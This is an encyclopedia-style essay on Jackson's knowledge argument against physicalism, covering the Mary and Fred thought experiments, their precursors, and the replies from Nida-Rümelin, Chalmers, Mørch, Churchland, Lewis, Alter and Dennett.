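# Jackson's knowledge argument: can books teach what an experience is like?

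## Mary, Fred and the argument against physicalism

The knowledge argument is an argument in the philosophy of mind that conscious experience has features no physical science describes. The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson gave it its best-known form in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), with a story about Mary, a scientist who knows everything physical about colour vision but has never seen a colour. It is an argument against physicalism, the view that everything, minds included, is physical, so that the physical facts fix all the facts. Most philosophers end up rejecting the argument, according to Gertler's *The Knowledge Argument* (2005), but physicalists agree on little about where it goes wrong. Jackson also gave it up in the late 1990s and now defends physicalism.

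### Physical information and qualia

Physical information consists of everything in completed physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience, along with the causal and functional facts that follow from it. A functional fact is about a state's role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. For instance, injury causes pain, and pain makes people wince and limp. Jackson counts such facts as physical because anyone who was clever enough and knew enough about a nervous system, its surroundings and its history could work them out. This broad definition should leave less for someone with all the physical information to miss.

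Jackson did not try to define "physical" exactly and thought his argument did not need a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* entry roughly defines physical knowledge as knowledge that someone could express without irreducibly mental words. This includes the results of experiments on perception, if they are described without words for how things feel. The entry warns against defining physical *facts* in the same way, since some physicalists think that non-mental vocabulary cannot express every physical fact.

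Qualia are the qualities that make an experience feel as it does, such as the look of red or the hurtfulness of pain. Jackson's list includes pangs of jealousy and the taste of a lemon. Phenomenal knowledge is knowing what it is like to have a certain experience. This definition leaves open what kind of knowledge that is, because much of the dispute is about that question.

Jackson, a self-described "qualia freak", thought a very short argument was good enough: nothing physical you could tell a person captures the smell of a rose, so physicalism is false. But this persuades only people who accept the premise, and many do not. So Jackson looked for premises that nearly everyone would grant, and found them in the stories of Mary and Fred.

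### Fred's tomatoes

Fred has better colour vision than anyone on record. When he is shown a batch of ripe tomatoes, he sorts them into two roughly equal groups, and he sorts them into the same groups again after being blindfolded while they are shuffled. Fred explains that most of what other people call red looks to him like two colours, which he has named "red1" and "red2". To him they are as different from each other as yellow and blue. He has tried to teach his friends the difference and failed. Physiologists who examine him find that his optical system separates two groups of wavelengths in the red part of the spectrum as sharply as other people's systems separate yellow from blue.

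Jackson thinks people should believe Fred when he says he sees an extra colour. In H. G. Wells's story "The Country of the Blind", a sighted man comes to a community where everyone is blind, and the villagers treat his ability to avoid ditches as just an ability, not a sign that he can see. People who denied that Fred sees an extra colour would be making the same mistake.

Investigators want to know what Fred's extra colour is like. They could find out that his cones respond differently to certain light, or that he has an extra type of cone, and that this gives him a wider range of the brain states responsible for his sorting. Even if they learned everything about his body, behaviour and history that a physical account can include, they still seem not to know what the extra colour is like.

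To press the point, Jackson imagines that Fred leaves his body to science and surgeons transplant his optical system into someone else. People would be excited that somebody could finally find out what Fred had been struggling to tell his friends about. But their excitement would make no sense if the investigators had already known everything about Fred. The investigators had all the physical information, so Jackson concludes that there was more to know about Fred than that.

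### Mary's release

Jackson admits that Fred and his colour are rhetorical devices. The same point can be made with ordinary people and familiar colours. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from inside a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision and acquires all the physical information there is about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky and use words like "red" and "blue". She knows which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina, and how the nervous system then produces the movements of throat and lungs needed to say "The sky is blue". Jackson argues, half-jokingly, that a person could learn all this without colour television, because otherwise the Open University, the British institution that taught by broadcast, would have had to use colour.

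Then Mary leaves the room or gets a colour television. Jackson found it "just obvious" that she learns something. He concluded that her earlier knowledge was incomplete, even though she had all the physical information, and that physicalism is therefore false. The same argument applies to taste, hearing, bodily sensations and any other state that has qualia.

Readers cannot see the extra colour that Fred sees, so they have to take its existence on trust. With Mary, they already know what she is missing. They can also compare Mary before and after she first sees colour, instead of having to compare two people.

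Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, also gave Mary books and lectures, and widened her studies from vision to everything. She now knows all the physical facts about people and their environment, including "everything in completed physics, chemistry, and neurophysiology". Jackson adds that she will not say "ho, hum" when she first sees something red.

### The argument in steps

The 1986 paper also sets the argument out in numbered form. In substance it runs:

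1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical about other people.
2. Before her release, Mary does not know everything about other people, since on getting out she discovers something about them.
3. So there are truths about other people, and about Mary herself, that the physicalist's account leaves out.

Jackson's argument depends on what Mary did not know about other people's experiences. Her own experience of red begins only when she leaves the room, so before then there were no facts about it for her to miss, and a physicalist can agree that she learns new facts once her brain enters new states. The problem for physicalism, according to Jackson, is that the people she had studied for years were seeing red the whole time, and their experiences had a feature, conspicuous to them, that she did not know about.

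Physicalists might ask why they have to treat complete physical knowledge as complete knowledge. Jackson replies by describing a possible world, W(P), which matches ours in every physical respect and in which the physical facts are all there is to know. If someone in our world could know every physical fact and still have something left to learn, our world must differ from W(P). The two worlds match physically, so our world must contain a non-physical fact. This argument assumes that whatever Mary still has to learn is a further fact, rather than a new way of grasping a fact she already knew. Many critics deny this assumption.

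The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* identifies three claims that the Mary story has to establish. The complete-knowledge claim is that Mary knows everything physical before her release. The learning claim is that she learns something when she first sees colour. The non-deducibility claim is that, if the first two are true, she could not have used what she already knew to work out what she learns.

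Without the non-deducibility claim, the argument would prove very little. A student can know the axioms of geometry and still be surprised by a theorem, and nobody concludes that the theorem describes a separate realm. If Mary had merely failed to think hard enough, her ignorance would not count against physicalism. Jackson found it very hard to believe that more logic would have helped her. In his view, she will not say on leaving the room that she could have inferred all this before.

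Nor does the argument depend on what Mary can imagine. Jackson's contention is that she would not *know* what seeing red is like; perhaps she could imagine it, perhaps not. Gertler takes this further. Mary could swallow a hallucinogen in her room and have the very experience that other people have in front of a ripe tomato. The argument would survive, provided that she could not tell whether she was having the tomato experience or the one people get from grass. (She could find out by scanning her own brain at the time, but Gertler counts that as tantamount to leaving the room.)

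### Deducible and necessary

A truth is a priori deducible from other truths if a person can get to it from them by reasoning alone. For example, anyone who knows that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man can deduce that Socrates is mortal without any further observation.

Metaphysical necessity is truth in every possible world, including worlds with different laws of nature. The standard example, from the American philosopher Saul Kripke, is that water is H2O. On Kripke's view, a liquid that looked and tasted just like water but had a different molecular structure would not be water, so water could not have been anything other than H2O. But nobody could have discovered this by reasoning alone. If Kripke is right, a truth can be metaphysically necessary without being a priori deducible.

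The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if Mary cannot deduce what red looks like from everything physical she knows, this refutes physicalism only if physicalism requires such truths to be deducible. Jackson held that it does. Many physicalists hold that it requires only that the physical facts *necessitate* the facts about experience, and they compare the tie between brain states and qualia to the tie between H2O and water. In the 1990s, Jackson answered that facts about water do become deducible once a person knows enough about H2O.

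### New knowledge and new facts

What Mary gains may be propositional knowledge, an ability or acquaintance. Propositional knowledge is knowledge that something is the case, and it can rule out possibilities. Knowing that the bus leaves at nine, for instance, can rule out that it leaves at ten. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is an ability, and a person can read a great deal about bicycles without acquiring it. Gertler similarly argues that if knowing the truths were enough, baseball teams would recruit physicists to hit curve balls. Acquaintance is direct awareness of a thing or quality, such as someone gains by visiting a city they had only read about.

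Jackson's argument works only if what Mary gains includes propositional knowledge. If she gains only an ability or a first acquaintance with a quality, her books could still have contained every truth.

Even if Mary does gain propositional knowledge, that does not by itself refute physicalism, because the phrase "physical information" is ambiguous, as Terence Horgan pointed out in 1984. It can mean what a person learns from an adequate physical theory, or it can mean information about physical things and their physical properties, however a person comes by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly separates two versions of the argument. In the weaker version, Mary has complete physical knowledge about colour vision but lacks some knowledge about it, so some knowledge is not physical knowledge. In the stronger version, Mary knows all the physical facts about colour vision but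 not all the facts about it, so some facts are not physical facts. Physicalism is compatible with the weaker conclusion but not with the stronger one, which Jackson wanted to establish.

The encyclopedia's example of John shows why the weaker claim does not entail the stronger. John is in Amsterdam, but he has forgotten that he is John and thinks he is in Venice. He may know that John is in Amsterdam without knowing that he himself is. When he finds out, he gains knowledge, but most philosophers would deny that he has discovered a new fact about where anybody is. He already knew the fact and now knows it in another way. So a person's knowledge can be incomplete even if she knows every fact, and perhaps Mary's was incomplete in this way.

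The comparison may hold, but it needs an argument of its own. Jackson had already considered knowledge like John's in 1982, when he distinguished two things Fred knows when he looks at his special tomatoes: how the experience differs from seeing ordinary red, and that he himself is having it. Only Fred can know the second in the way he does, and Jackson agreed that this is no problem for physicalism. His objection concerned only the quality of the experience, which the recipient of Fred's optical system could also come to know. John's case therefore shows that gaining new knowledge doesn't always mean learning a new fact, but it doesn't show that learning about a quality is anything like finding out where you are.

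Some of this depends on what "fact" means. People sometimes use the word so that every new way of representing the world brings a new fact. In that sense Mary does learn a new fact, and the physicalist should drop the claim that all facts are physical. In a coarser sense, a fact is a portion of reality, however anyone thinks about it, and the physicalist should say that Mary learns no new fact. Gertler regards the choice as purely verbal. The coarser sense makes the stronger conclusion easier to state, because a new fact is then a new portion of reality.

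If the stronger conclusion is right, experiences have properties that no physical account includes. This is a dualism of properties, and Gertler notes that it is all the argument warrants. It would not prove that people have souls, because the thing that has the properties could still be a brain.

### An archangel, a Martian and a bat

The idea predates 1982. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, imagined a mathematical archangel who can do any calculation and can perceive the structure of atoms as easily as people perceive haystacks. If all chemical behaviour follows from the arrangement of particles, the archangel can deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen combine under an electric discharge, that the resulting ammonia has three hydrogen atoms to each nitrogen atom, and that it dissolves readily in water, but he cannot deduce how it smells. At most he could predict changes in the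 lining of the nose, the olfactory nerves and so on. Broad concluded that the laws connecting particles with smells and colours must be "emergent", meaning that nobody could derive them from the laws that govern the parts.

In 1958 the philosopher Herbert Feigl asked what a Martian with no sense of compassion or piety could know about an armistice commemoration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Martian could predict everything the humans did there, including what they said, but would lack the imagery and empathy that come from having had such feelings. Feigl still believed that experiences are brain processes. Maxwell (1968) believed this too, but held in *Understanding Sensations* that there are facts about sensations that no physical theory can describe. Both are early examples of philosophers who accepted a gap in knowledge without becoming dualists.

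Howard Robinson, who did draw the dualist conclusion, published a story very similar to Mary's in the same year as Jackson. His scientist is deaf and knows everything about the physical processes of hearing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dualism retells the story, naming the scientist Harpo and adding an operation that lets him hear.

The precursor most often compared with Jackson's argument is Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974). Nagel holds that an organism is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. Bats find their way by sonar, a sense humans lack, and a human who tries to imagine it can imagine only what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat. Humans, and even Martians, could understand the physical facts about a bat's brain, but the facts about its experience seem open only to creatures that can take up something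 like a bat's point of view.

Jackson distinguished his argument from Nagel's for two reasons. He took Nagel to be asking what it is like to be a particular creature, whereas his own question was about a property of Fred's experience. He also thought Nagel was concerned with how far people can extrapolate from familiar experiences to unfamiliar ones, and physicalists make no claims about the powers of human imagination. If physicalism were true, nobody would need to imagine or extrapolate, because the information would already be there.

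The first of these contrasts looks overstated. Nagel says that the point of view is a *type*, which many individuals can share, and that one person can know the quality of another's experience if the two people are similar enough. Jackson is more convincing about imagination, which takes up a good deal of Nagel's paper. Mary's case avoids that issue because nearly everybody has had the experience she lacks. The two philosophers differ most plainly in their conclusions. Nagel thought it would be a mistake to infer that physicalism is false, and held instead that nobody yet understands how it could be true.

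Jackson set aside a further argument, which appeals to possible beings without consciousness, now called zombies by philosophers. According to this argument, no amount of physical information about people logically entails that they feel anything, so there is a possible world that contains exact physical copies of everyone here but no conscious life. Actual people have something those copies lack, and it cannot be physical. Jackson did not dispute the inference but saw a problem with its starting point, since some people sincerely deny that such copies are possible, and at least one philosopher who used to find them possible had come to doubt it. Someone convinced by Mary's story may well go on to accept that zombies are possible, but that belief would then rest on the knowledge argument rather than support it.

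He added that two worlds alike in every natural respect must plausibly also be alike in beauty, even if nobody can reduce beauty to natural qualities. If qualia depend on the physical in the same way, zombies are impossible, but Mary could still learn something that physics leaves out.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the two sides reach an impasse over the archangel, with one insisting that he would not know the smell and the other that he would. A physicalist who insists that Mary knew all along what red looks like has more to explain, because she *seems* to find out when she leaves the room. This is right, though the difference comes more from her release than from Mary herself. The transplant in Fred's story has the same effect, and Broad came close to it when he allowed that the archangel might smell the ammonia for himself. The encyclopedia also credits Jackson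 with giving reasons for the step from Mary's ignorance to the falsity of physicalism, a step earlier writers had mostly taken without argument.

### Which step to reject

The stronger conclusion, that there are non-physical facts, requires inferring from Mary's complete physical knowledge that she knows every physical fact, and from her learning something that she learns a new fact. Anyone who grants both inferences has to accept non-physical facts. The main views differ over which part of this reasoning to reject, and some physicalists reject more than one part.

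| What happens to Mary | What defenders of this view reject |
|---|---|
| She learns a fact that physics leaves out | Nothing. Jackson held this view in 1982 and combined it with epiphenomenalism, the view that brain events cause qualia but qualia have no effects on the physical world. |
| She learns nothing new | The learning claim. Someone who really knew everything physical would already know what seeing red is like. |
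| She gains abilities | The assumption that her gain is propositional knowledge. On the ability hypothesis, phenomenal knowledge consists of abilities to recognise, remember and imagine an experience. |
| She gains acquaintance | The same assumption. She becomes directly aware of a quality about which she already knew the truths. |
| She learns an old fact through a new concept | The step from new knowledge to a new fact. She acquires a phenomenal concept, which a person is said to get only by having the experience or one suitably like it. Many who hold this view also deny that physicalism requires facts about experience to be a priori deducible. |
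| She learns a physical fact that her books could not teach | The complete-knowledge claim, or the step from it to her knowing every physical fact. |
| She learns no new truth about experience, though she does gain abilities (Jackson's later view) | The claim that she learns new truths. Jackson now accepts representationalism, the view that how an experience feels is a matter of how it represents things as being. |

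## The view that Mary learns a fact physics leaves out

Defenders of the knowledge argument argue that Mary learns a fact when she sees red. They conclude that physicalism is false, because her complete physics did not include that fact. Few philosophers hold this view, but some common objections target claims Jackson never made. Jackson said in 1986 that his argument does not depend on what Mary can imagine, that better logical reasoning would not help her, and that the knowledge she lacked was about other people's experiences.

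Jackson admitted that he could not prove his premises. But he thought they were highly plausible and that the conclusion followed from them, and he considered this about as good an objection to physicalism as anyone could expect.

### Marianna and the four slides

If Mary's discovery is about other people, her story combines two steps. She has to see what red looks like and learn that ripe tomatoes look this way to everyone else. Martine Nida-Rümelin's *What Mary Couldn't Know* (1995) separates these steps with the story of Marianna.

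Marianna grows up without colour, as Mary does. Then, still indoors, she is shown coloured things that don't reveal which colour is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists abstract paintings, red chairs and blue tables, and excludes yellow bananas and pictures of the sky. Psychologists show her a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide, and ask which has the colour she believes normal people experience when they look at the sky. Marianna has heard how beautiful the sky is on a sunny summer day, so after some reflection she picks the red slide, which impresses her most.

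Marianna gets it wrong even though she has believed since before she saw any colours that the sky looks blue to people with normal sight. Nida-Rümelin distinguishes two senses of "believe". In the non-phenomenal sense, Marianna believes that the sky looks blue, as her friends could have told her. In the phenomenal sense, which involves a concept she got from seeing colours, she believes that it looks red. She corrects the phenomenal belief when she goes outside and sees the sky.

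Marianna's case helps the defenders because she could already recognise, remember and imagine blue before she went outside, so seeing the sky gave her none of those abilities. It did correct her mistake about how the sky looks to other people. A person can only be mistaken about something that is true or false, so she seems to have gained propositional knowledge.

But a physicalist can explain that gain fairly easily. Learning which slide matches the sky is rather like learning which dot on a map is the town you are in. Marianna could even have found the answer indoors, by scanning her own brain as she looked at each slide and checking the results against her textbooks. According to the encyclopedia, Robert Stalnaker places the puzzling achievement earlier, when a person first sees colours and learns what they are like. This seems right, so if physics leaves something out, Marianna learned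 it when she first saw the coloured chairs and tables.

David Chalmers, a prominent dualist, analyses what a person gains on first seeing a colour in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (2003). He points out that even in her room Mary can think of the look of red as the quality that red things typically cause in normal people. Once she sees a tomato, she can also think of it as "this quality, whatever it happens to be". But she also gains what Chalmers calls a pure phenomenal concept, which picks out the quality by what it is like rather than by its causes or by pointing to it.

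Chalmers compares Mary to Jack, whose friend Jill shows him her favourite shape, a circle. Jack can now think that her favourite shape is *this* shape, but he could have thought that whatever she had shown him. He can also think that this shape is a circle, which is informative even if he has never seen a circle before. When Mary thinks that *this* quality is the one she now has a pure concept of, her thought is informative in the same way.

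Many physicalists can accept this. Chalmers himself says his analysis assumes that phenomenal concepts do not reduce to physical or functional ones, and plenty of physicalists agree. To reach dualism, defenders add that experiences reveal their own nature. The look and taste of water do not reveal what water is, so chemists had to discover it. Qualia, on this view, have no hidden aspects, and someone who attends closely to a pain does not need a scientist to tell her what pain is. Philip Goff argued in 2017, in a passage the encyclopedia quotes, that if Mary's new concept reveals the nature of red experiences, and she had already learned their complete nature from physics, she should have had nothing left to learn about it. That is hard to dispute if the concept does reveal the experience's nature, so physicalists who accept phenomenal concepts have to deny that it does.

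### Structure and dynamics

Nobody has seen completed physics, so a critic may ask how anyone can be sure that Mary couldn't work out from it what red looks like. The structure and dynamics argument, which goes back to Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, offers a reason. In outline:

1. All physical truths are truths about structure and dynamics, that is, about how things stand to one another and how this changes.
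2. From truths about structure and dynamics, a person can deduce only more truths about structure and dynamics.
3. Truths about what experiences are like are not truths about structure and dynamics.
4. So nobody can deduce truths about what experiences are like from the physical truths.

Torin Alter's *The Matter of Consciousness* (2023), a book-length defence of the knowledge argument, makes "structure" more precise. Information is structural if statements with only "logical, mathematical, nomic, and perhaps spatiotemporal vocabulary" can fully express it, where "nomic" means relating to laws of nature.

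Physics describes an electron's charge by how charged things attract and repel each other, and its mass by how hard it is to accelerate. Particles combine into molecules, molecules into cell membranes, and eventually into neurons, which fire when charged atoms rush across their membranes. At every level Mary can work out the larger patterns from the smaller ones. She can even learn a good deal about colour experience this way, for instance that orange is more like red than like blue, because that is a fact about how colours relate to each other. But even if she knew every such relation, she would still wonder what the colours look like.

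Step 2 may seem like a trick with words. Churchland (1985) pointed out in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* that no theory entails interesting statements in a vocabulary it lacks. The word "temperature" does not occur in statistical mechanics, so nothing about temperature strictly follows from it, yet scientists have reduced temperature to the motion of molecules. Defenders can answer that anyone who understands the word "temperature" knows roughly what temperature does, such as making mercury expand, and can see that moving molecules would do the same. But understanding what red looks like doesn't seem to be a matter of knowing what anything does. This is a good answer, but it makes the argument depend almost entirely on step 3, which won't persuade anyone who thinks an experience is nothing more than its causal role.

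Mărăşoiu (2020), in *The Structure and Dynamics Argument against Materialism Revisited*, rejects step 1. Pure physical theory may be purely structural, but he denies that the physical truths about everyday objects are. Alter and Pereboom (2023) argue that defenders can restate the argument without assuming that physics describes only structure. Cutter, in *Against the Middle Ground*, describes one broader principle, on which no collection of truths that aren't about experience entails any truth that is. This principle holds up whatever physicists discover, but it is so close to what Jackson's critics deny that it gives them little reason to change their minds.

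The argument may also make Mary unnecessary. According to the encyclopedia, Tom McClelland argues that we should trust the intuition that Mary learns something only if we have a reason to think completed science wouldn't entail the facts about experience, and that if we have such a reason, we don't need Mary. I think her story is still evidence for step 3, since it describes someone who has all the structure and still seems to be missing something.

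Even a complete success here would establish only that facts about experience are not deducible, which many physicalists can accept.

### Why people avoid pain

Mørch (2019), in *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, builds a new version of the argument on pain, because learning what pain feels like may explain a lot, while learning what red looks like explains very little. Her Mary knows all the physiology of pain but was born unable to feel it. She finds a cure, tries it on herself, and badly burns her hand. Mørch thinks Mary now learns what pain is like and also that people try to avoid it *because* it feels like this.

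According to Mørch, no explanation in physics is as satisfying as the explanation that people avoid pain because of how it feels. The laws of physics explain the laws of chemistry, but nothing further explains why the fundamental laws of physics hold. The explanation of why people avoid pain leaves no such question. Someone who has just burned her hand doesn't wonder why that feeling makes people want it to stop.

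Feeling pain also lets a person predict behaviour. Mørch imagines Maya, who has never been in pain and, unlike Mary, does not know that people avoid it. Maya steps barefoot on a sharp nail. From that single experience, she can predict that she and everyone else who feels this will try to avoid it, unless they have some reason not to. In physics, by contrast, people learn the basic regularities only by generalising from repeated observations. Mørch concludes that some explanatory facts cannot be known without experience, and that these facts are not physical, since all physical facts can be known without it.

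The rule that people try to avoid pain has exceptions. People put up with pain to clean a wound, and some seek it because pleasure comes with it. Mørch treats these as cases where another motive interferes. Somebody who is paralysed and believes that nothing will help may stop trying, so Mørch is prepared to restrict the rule to people who believe they can avoid the pain.

Pain asymbolia is a harder case for Mørch's claim. Patients with this disorder report pains that they have no inclination to avoid. Following the philosopher Nikola Grahek, Mørch divides normal pain into a sensation and a feeling of unpleasantness. Asymbolic pain lacks the unpleasantness, and she restricts her claim to pain that has both.

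This restriction could make the claim trivial, because if "unpleasant" just means "such that people try to avoid it", Maya has only learned a definition. Mørch replies that Maya can pick out the feeling simply as "like *this*", and that it is not a contradiction to say that something feels like this but repels no one. She argues that this is still inconceivable if pain has its effects because of how it feels. By contrast, solid objects passing through each other is inconceivable only if "solid" *means* that they don't.

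Mørch grants that a person can conceive of pain without avoidance by supposing that pain has no effects, or that some external law of nature gives it the effects it has. She replies that pain *appears* to act through its feel, and that people should trust appearances unless they have a reason not to. A physicalist might answer that evolution would make the connection between pain and avoidance seem self-evident anyway, since animals that needed several burns to learn about fire would do badly. Mørch accepts that this might explain Maya's prediction, but doubts that it explains the sense of understanding, because other inborn expectations bring no such sense. Babies seem to expect that objects cannot act on each other at a distance, for example, yet adults can conceive of such action. This does not refute the physicalist's answer, because one example of a weaker bias does not rule out a stronger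 one.

Her version makes it harder to reply that Mary gains a new ability or concept rather than a new fact. Either could explain why Mary's knowledge seems new to her, but it is less clear how either would explain why people avoid pain.

### Lectures on ectoplasm

Churchland's best-known objection is that the argument would "prove far too much". He imagines that minds depend on a non-material substance, "ectoplasm", and that Mary is an "ectoplasmologist" who learns everything lectures can teach her about the ectoplasmic processes behind vision. She would still not know what it is like to see red, so by Jackson's reasoning dualism is false too. Churchland concluded that such arguments show nothing either way, and attributed their failure to a shift in the meaning of "knows".

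Jackson replied that black-and-white lectures would not give Mary the dualist's whole story. They could teach her some things about qualia, such as that physicalists leave them out, or that the quale of yellow differs from the quale of blue nearly as much as white differs from black. But a dualist believes there is more to qualia than this, and has no reason to think television could convey the rest. The physicalist's story is different, because people can learn physics without a colour television. An equally good argument against dualism would have to start with a Mary who knows everything there is to know *according to dualism*, and it isn't plausible that she could learn all that in her room.

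This works against Churchland. The argument does count against the ectoplasm theory, on which the hidden make-up and laws of some substance account for all mental phenomena. Ectoplasm is one more mechanism, and lectures about a mechanism teach structure and dynamics whatever it is made of. But Jackson never held that theory, and called the ectoplasm "a bit of fun". An argument can refute several theories without proving too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradford Saad has used a Mary-style argument against another form of dualism. He argues that if Mary knew every physical truth and every truth about qualities such as colours, she still could not work out the truths about people's *awareness* of those qualities.

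The American philosopher David Lewis, a physicalist, made a stronger version of the objection in "What Experience Teaches" (1988). He observed that no lessons, in physics or any other subject, would teach Mary what an experience is like. She could study spirits, or a science nobody has invented yet, and still leave her room without knowing what red looks like. So if there is information about what red looks like, no teacher could pass it on to someone who had never seen colour. Lewis thought such information would be very peculiar, and preferred to say that Mary had lacked abilities rather than information.

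Jackson can still say that physics can be taught and qualia cannot, but this is an extra premise. Mary's story alone makes it plausible that lessons can't teach everything, and a physicalist might suppose that some physical facts are among the things they can't teach.

Defenders who accept the structure and dynamics argument have a better answer, because they can explain why all lessons fail. On their view, words and diagrams can convey relations to anybody, but can convey a quality only to someone who has already experienced it or something like it. If so, a dualist should expect what Lewis observed. Lewis should expect it too, since he thinks Mary gains an ability, and people don't usually learn abilities such as swimming from lectures. His observation therefore favours neither side, but it does mean that Jackson can't simply infer that physics left something out because Mary's lessons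 did.

### Property dualism and Russellian monism

If the argument succeeds, the traditional conclusion is property dualism, the view that qualia are non-physical properties that a brain can have. Physics would be correct but incomplete, because a full account of the world would also need laws linking brain states to qualia. The main difficulty for property dualism is that if every physical event already has a physical cause, qualia seem to have no physical effects, a view called epiphenomenalism.

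Alter prefers a different conclusion, Russellian monism, named after Bertrand Russell. On this view, certain intrinsic properties constitute consciousness and also underlie the properties physics describes, such as mass and charge. Alter argues that the knowledge argument refutes every standard version of physicalism, meaning every version on which consciousness is based on what objective science reveals. He thinks that, with some further assumptions, the argument leads to Russellian monism.

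Chess is a rough analogy. A complete rulebook specifies how a bishop moves but not whether it is wood or ivory. Similarly, physics specifies what charge does but not what it is in itself. On this view, Mary has learned everything physics specifies, and when she sees a tomato she becomes aware of some of what physical things are in themselves.

Russellian monists disagree about what these intrinsic properties are like. Panpsychists hold that they are phenomenal, so that very simple experience exists at the most basic level of nature. Goff (2023) mentions in *Science vs Scientism in Consciousness Research* that he uses the knowledge argument, together with the zombie argument, to argue for panpsychism. Others hold that the properties are protophenomenal. According to the definition in Coleman and Alter's *Panpsychism and Russellian Monism* (2018), there is nothing it is like to have a single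 protophenomenal property, but many together can constitute an experience, perhaps when they have the right structure.

Russellian monism gives qualia a causal role without changing physics. If non-physical pains affected neurons, the brain would show regularities that physics could not explain, and most philosophers think the evidence is against this. Mørch suggests that physical regularities explain every physical event, as physicists suppose, while phenomenal powers explain why those regularities hold. Pain could then be the reason people pull their hands out of fires.

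Russellian monism has serious problems of its own. Nobody knows how countless tiny experiences, or ingredients of experience, could add up to one person's seeing a tomato. Cutter argues that the view is an unstable middle position, and the protophenomenal version does look vulnerable. If truths about experience are never entailed by truths about other things, then truths about protophenomenal properties don't entail them either, and Mary would still have something to learn even if she somehow knew all the protophenomenal truths. Panpsychists avoid this problem, but they have to believe that electrons, or whatever underlies them, involve experience.

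It is also debatable whether Russellian monism is a rival to physicalism. Some philosophers count as physical whatever belongs to the nature of the things physics describes, even if physics cannot describe it. By that standard, Russellian monism can be a form of physicalism. Mørch says that neither her argument nor Jackson's is meant to refute physicalism in this broad sense. Both are directed against the narrower view that physics can describe everything there is. That view is still debated. In *Replies to Howell, Jackson, Kind, and Montero*, Alter (2024) answers four critics of his book, including Jackson.

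## The view that Mary would learn nothing new

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that Mary learns anything when she first sees red, although dualists, Russellian monists and most physicalists agree that she does. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he argued that people think she learns something because they never really imagine what the story asks them to. Mary is supposed to have *all* the physical information, which is so much that nobody tries to picture it. People instead picture someone who knows a great deal, perhaps everything scientists know today, and rightly conclude that such a person would learn something. Dennett compared this to imagining that a woman is filthy rich in order to work out what would follow if she owned everything.

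### The blue banana

Dennett gave the story a new ending. Mary's captors decide to let her see a colour at last, and as a trick bring her a bright blue banana. She immediately tells them they have tried to fool her, because bananas are yellow and this one is blue.

Her explanation relies on two things she learned indoors. She knew that bananas are yellow, which she could have read in any book. Before the banana arrived, she had also listed exactly how a yellow, blue or green object would affect her nervous system and which thoughts she would have as a result. When she sees the banana, she notices that she is reacting in the way she had listed for blue. She concludes that the banana is blue and that someone is playing a trick on her.

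Matching her reactions to the list is hard because Mary can't see her own neurons. She has to recognise "from the inside" effects that she knows only from neurophysiology. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, she has a brain scanner, which would make this easy, but Dennett's Mary has none. He suggested that she could start with a conspicuous reaction that her brain has to only one colour. Suppose that red light makes her edgy, an example from elsewhere in his chapter. If she feels calm in front of the banana, she can rule out red without knowing what red looks like. Dennett thought that anyone who accepts this should accept that she can recognise her other reactions too, because she knows about all of them, not just the obvious ones.

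That last step is hasty, because people don't notice most of what their nervous systems do, and Mary couldn't use a reaction she can't notice. Still, she would need only a few noticeable differences to tell blue from yellow, so she might well spot the trick.

But she could spot it and still learn what blue looks like. Someone who has read that Sichuan pepper numbs the tongue can identify it at the first mouthful without having known how it tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a Mary who can name the first colour she sees gains many new beliefs as a result, such as that roses look like *this* to other people. Dennett's Mary would do better than Marianna did with her four slides, but matching colours to their names was the easier part of what Marianna had to learn.

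Dennett meant something stronger, that Mary had worked out what seeing blue would be like *before* she saw it. In *Sweet Dreams* (2005) he complained that most readers had missed this point. He said she deduced it, in a proof that took 4,765 steps for red and another 300 for green. He had made up the numbers, and he invited his critics to show that no such proof could exist. In his view, they can't just say it's obvious that none could, because it also seems obvious that the Sun moves and the Earth doesn't.

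Dennett thought that his ending and Jackson's were two fantasies with equal authority, and he never claimed that the banana story proves that Mary learns nothing. Jackson's ending has some extra support because it fits what happens whenever real people meet a new colour or taste. But no real person has had anything like Mary's information, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Byrne (2006), reviewing the collection *There's Something About Mary*, points out that Dennett has also conceded that the correct physical account of colour experience is too complicated to imagine easily. Byrne finds it odd that Dennett learned this from what Dennett himself called an "intuition pump", a story that draws out a gut reaction without giving a reason for it.

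### Bach, triangles and Paris by moonlight

Dennett expected such a proof to be possible because he thought qualia are nothing more than dispositions to react. His example is a Lutheran in Leipzig in about 1725, hearing a new Bach cantata. Bach built these pieces around hymn tunes his congregation knew well, and an echo of one would stir strong feelings. Modern listeners lack those associations and have others that get in the way. If a lost cantata turned up with the opening of "Rudolph the Red-Nosed Reindeer" as its main theme, nobody today could hear it as the Leipzigers would have. But people could list every difference between the Leipzigers' reactions and their own, and Dennett thought no mystery would then remain.

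This is convincing about Bach, but modern listeners can already hear the notes. They use the list to adjust an experience they have, which Mary can't do because she has no experience of colour.

Dennett asked his critics for an argument that Mary must learn something, and the philosopher William Lycan offered one. Lycan argued that what a person knows about seeing blue is very hard to put into words. People end up saying "it's like *this*", and nobody can deduce a "this" from impersonal science. Dennett replied that Lycan had shown only that a description is difficult, not that it is impossible. A few words can prepare someone for their first triangle, and a few thousand can convey Paris by moonlight, so Dennett saw no reason to assume that ten billion words on seeing red would fail Mary. He also compared the look of red to the torn edge of a cardboard box. The edge defies description, and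 the only practical way to recognise it is to hold up the other half. But it is just a shape that contains a lot of information, and someone who had all of that information could make a copy.

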